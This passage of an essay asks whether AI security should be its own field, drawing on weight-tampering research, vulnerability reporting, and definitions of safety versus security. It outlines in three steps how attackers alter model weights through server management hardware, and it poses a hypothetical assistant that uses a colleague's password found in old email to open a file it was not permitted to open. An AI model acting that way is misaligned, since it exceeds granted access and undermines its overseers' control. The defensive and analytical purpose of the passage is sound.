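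Vulnerability reporting is another part of cybersecurity that might only need adapting. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it privately to the supplier, which confirms and fixes it before the details become public. Often a coordinator helps and the flaw gets a public identification number. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2023 for adapting this system to AI. CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, has since worked on the same problem. The Amazon Q incident already has an entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.

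That incident was easy to catalogue because it involved specific malicious code in a specific version of a program. An attack that works in six summaries out of ten is harder to confirm, especially if the supplier changes the model between the report and the test. A useful report would have to give the model's version, the number of attempts and the success rate. It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. Participants in the spring 2025 Gray Swan competition succeeded more than 62,000 times. A separate entry for each success would be absurd, but a single entry stating that models follow instructions in data wouldn't help anyone fix a product. These problems call for new rules within the reporting system, but not obviously for a second system.

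A separate field might also repeat mistakes that an older one has already made. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the secret key. People working on adversarial machine learning learned a similar lesson when a series of defences failed against attacks designed for them. Researchers defeated thirteen such defences in 2020 and twelve more in 2025, so some designers evidently still don't account for attackers who know how their defences work.

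People from cybersecurity can also bring the wrong lessons. The NCSC's David C worries about experienced web developers who expect prompt injection to have a fix like the one for SQL injection. A team needs someone who knows why weak tests give misleading results and someone who knows why a language model can't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, and this matters more than which department employs them.

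### A test case in data-centre hardware

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that both sides can use as evidence. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, describes how Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was running on an Nvidia computing platform. In one test, they greatly increased the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

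The attack works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker gets onto a network that can reach either a data processing unit, a chip that helps run a data centre, or a baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing a server remotely.
2. If certain security settings are off, the attacker can use the data processing unit to read and change the server's memory.
3. The attacker changes the weights held in that memory, and the model begins to give different answers.

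Eclypsium says this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing the industry didn't already know and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks "fundamentally the same" as any others that use direct access to memory.

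FitzPatrick's remark supports the case for staying within cybersecurity. The attacker's way in, the protection against it and at least one way to detect the change are all conventional. A model's weights don't change during inference, so the operator can hash the weights in memory and compare the result with the hash of the original. The operator would have to repeat the check, because the attacker can strike after the model has loaded, and protect the checking program from the same attacker. This is difficult engineering, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what the weights do.

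Other recent research suggests that the conventional weaknesses are common. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in server management systems from eight suppliers in August 2026. Counting these, attackers could get into about a third of the management controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, up from about 12%. According to Scripps News, the same vulnerabilities offer a way into the hardware in Eclypsium's scenario. Moore's sample included servers not used for AI, and the full attack also depends on disabled protections, so his figures don't show what share of AI servers are open to it.

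The case for a new field is stronger once the attacker is inside the system. To change an answer about Taiwan without visibly damaging the rest of the model, the attacker has to know which weights to alter and by how much, a problem closely related to planting a backdoor. The victim then has to work out what the changes did. A specialist can read the altered instructions in an ordinary program and work out their effect, but an investigator at the benefits office could list every altered weight and still not know which claims the assistant had got wrong.

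As a sensible first step, the office could run its logged questions through both the altered model and a clean copy and compare the answers. This needs little knowledge of machine learning. But if the supplier had shipped the altered weights in the first place, the hash would match and the office would have no clean copy for the comparison. Eclypsium's attack is mostly a cybersecurity problem because the original model was sound.

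### The boundary with AI safety

If AI security is a field, it also needs a boundary with AI safety. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem, so the two terms overlap in some official documents. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose dividing them by intent. They define a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. NSPM-11's definition also includes these last three properties.

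They use a message from Alice to Bob to show that a protection that works well against accidents can be worthless against an adversary. If the line is noisy, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different result, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. But Eve, who wants to change the message, can calculate a new checksum to match her version. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that Eve doesn't have.

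Natural trojans, the accidental weaknesses that caused false alarms in TrojAI, are hard to place in this division. Suppose most genuine letters in the mail sorter's training data had a fold across the middle, and the sorter learned to treat a fold as a sign that a letter is genuine. If it flags an honest claimant's unfolded letter as a forgery, the harm is unintended and the failure is one of safety. If a forger discovers the pattern and folds a forgery to exploit it, the failure is one of security. Both failures come from the same flaw, and training the sorter on folded and unfolded examples of both genuine and forged letters would repair it.

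Intent is therefore more useful for classifying incidents than for classifying flaws. Lin and colleagues accept that a safety flaw can create a security risk, so the example doesn't refute them. But it is a reason not to assign safety and security to teams that never talk to each other, because both teams would have the same flaw to fix.

An agent that exceeds its authority without an attacker is harder to classify. Suppose a clerk tells the assistant to clear a backlog. The assistant has no permission to open one of the files, but it finds a colleague's password in an old email and uses that. Nobody has attacked anything, so under Lin and colleagues' definitions this is a safety failure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines AI security more widely, to include containing "potentially malicious AI agents". Government practice is closer to the wider definition,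 since NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly issued the October advice on control incidents. The office would also use familiar security remedies, such as changing the password, narrowing the assistant's permissions and searching the logs.

Alice's checksum suggests a reason for this overlap. It fails against Eve because, unlike noise, she reacts to it. An agent that keeps trying different ways to complete a task also reacts when a control blocks it, and may find a way round the control even though nobody wanted it to. A protection meant for random accidents could then fail for the same reason. When choosing a defence, it would be more useful to know whether the source of the failure can adapt to the defence than whether somebody intended harm.

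Lin and colleagues could answer that adaptation is a matter of degree, while it is usually clear whether a person attacked the system. That may be true in the benefits office, but RAND's study of hypothetical attacks on states found that governments could struggle to distinguish an attack from a malfunction. Intent still matters for other decisions, such as whether to call the police.

### Institutions, training and funding

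Begoli told GovCIO Media & Research that agencies need staff who understand AI very well and that such people are scarce. Securing an AI system also requires knowledge of cybersecurity, so people who can do it are presumably even scarcer. He advised agencies to train existing employees, form partnerships with universities and give people interesting work. None of this requires a separate profession, since a security analyst could take a course on machine learning or a machine learning engineer could take one on threat models.

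A separate field would be more useful for research that falls between machine learning and security. Machine learning researchers may see a test of an agent's permissions as mere engineering, and an estimate of an attack success rate may look like mere statistics to security researchers. A dedicated funding programme can pay for work that neither group would reward. But a small community might review its own papers and lose touch with both parent fields.

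The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, are working on a research agenda for AI security. D'Amico (2026) reports in *Securing AI Systems* that the National Science Foundation requested a two-day meeting on the subject, which took place in April 2026. According to the programme in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), one session was meant to define AI security and distinguish it from traditional cybersecurity and AI safety. Another covered how to adapt established principles such as least privilege, audit and layered defences. The organisers evidently considered both the new problems and the old methods important. They belonged to the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience, so the discussion took place within an existing cybersecurity institution.

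The meeting will inform an issue paper on what the Academies call the "emerging discipline" of AI security. According to the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, the paper will cover the limits of conventional cybersecurity models, new vulnerabilities and defences, and gaps in research, with an emphasis on protecting AI systems. The Academies still listed it as in progress in August 2026, so "emerging discipline" is part of the paper's assignment and not yet a conclusion drawn from the evidence. The Academies published a separate report in June, but it covers the effect of AI on cybersecurity in general (Galvin, 2026).

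### What experts put first

Gekker and colleagues, who have already produced their own agenda, argue that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", but that new methods should be developed only where AI-specific risks require them. They cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The survey is good evidence of neglect, although an organisation could correct that by having its existing security team check the tools.

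To choose priorities, the researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a preliminary list of about 60 projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work. They combined the results as follows:

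Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula assumes that all efforts contribute equally. If the researchers found one existing project on a topic, its score fell by half.

The table shows the five highest-ranked priorities on each of the published lists.

| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A shared collection of tools and guidance |
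| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules for what agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects weights and data in use | Risk management for agents |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Threat models for an AI that attacks its own host |

Auditing of AI companies had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the researchers left it off that list because it was already on the other.

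None of the paper's eighteen priorities is mainly about data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection, although several would help against them. Many concern institutions, and confidential computing would help against an attack like Eclypsium's. The experts who took part seem to have considered coordination at least as urgent as new defences for models. That supports spending more on AI security, but not necessarily the idea that it is a distinct science.

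The exact order of the importance list means very little. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The deterrence strategy came first with 46.89 points. Working backwards, this average requires nine scores, made up of four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2:

(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 0) / 9 = 422/9 ≈ 46.89

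If one person had rated it 4 instead of 5, it would have lost 10 points and fallen to seventh place. On the original scale its average was 4.0, lower than the roughly 4.4 for confidential computing, which ranked fourth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, that the groups were small and that they recruited participants mostly through professional networks.

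The researchers also disclose commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of those three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. According to the disclosure, both companies could benefit from the recommendations. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers examine the paper with these conflicts in mind.

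These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and outside experts supplied the scores. Still, the high ranking of red-teaming specifications, which match what Irregular sells, warrants more caution than the deterrence strategy, which only a government can adopt.

Clearer terminology ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues recommend a glossary that records competing definitions, workshops across research communities, and surveys of how people use the main terms. They warn against standardising too early, because some disagreements about words reflect real disagreements about the subject. While the terms remain unclear, a funder that offers money for "AI security" could receive one proposal for filtering hostile letters and another for imposing sanctions on countries that steal model weights.
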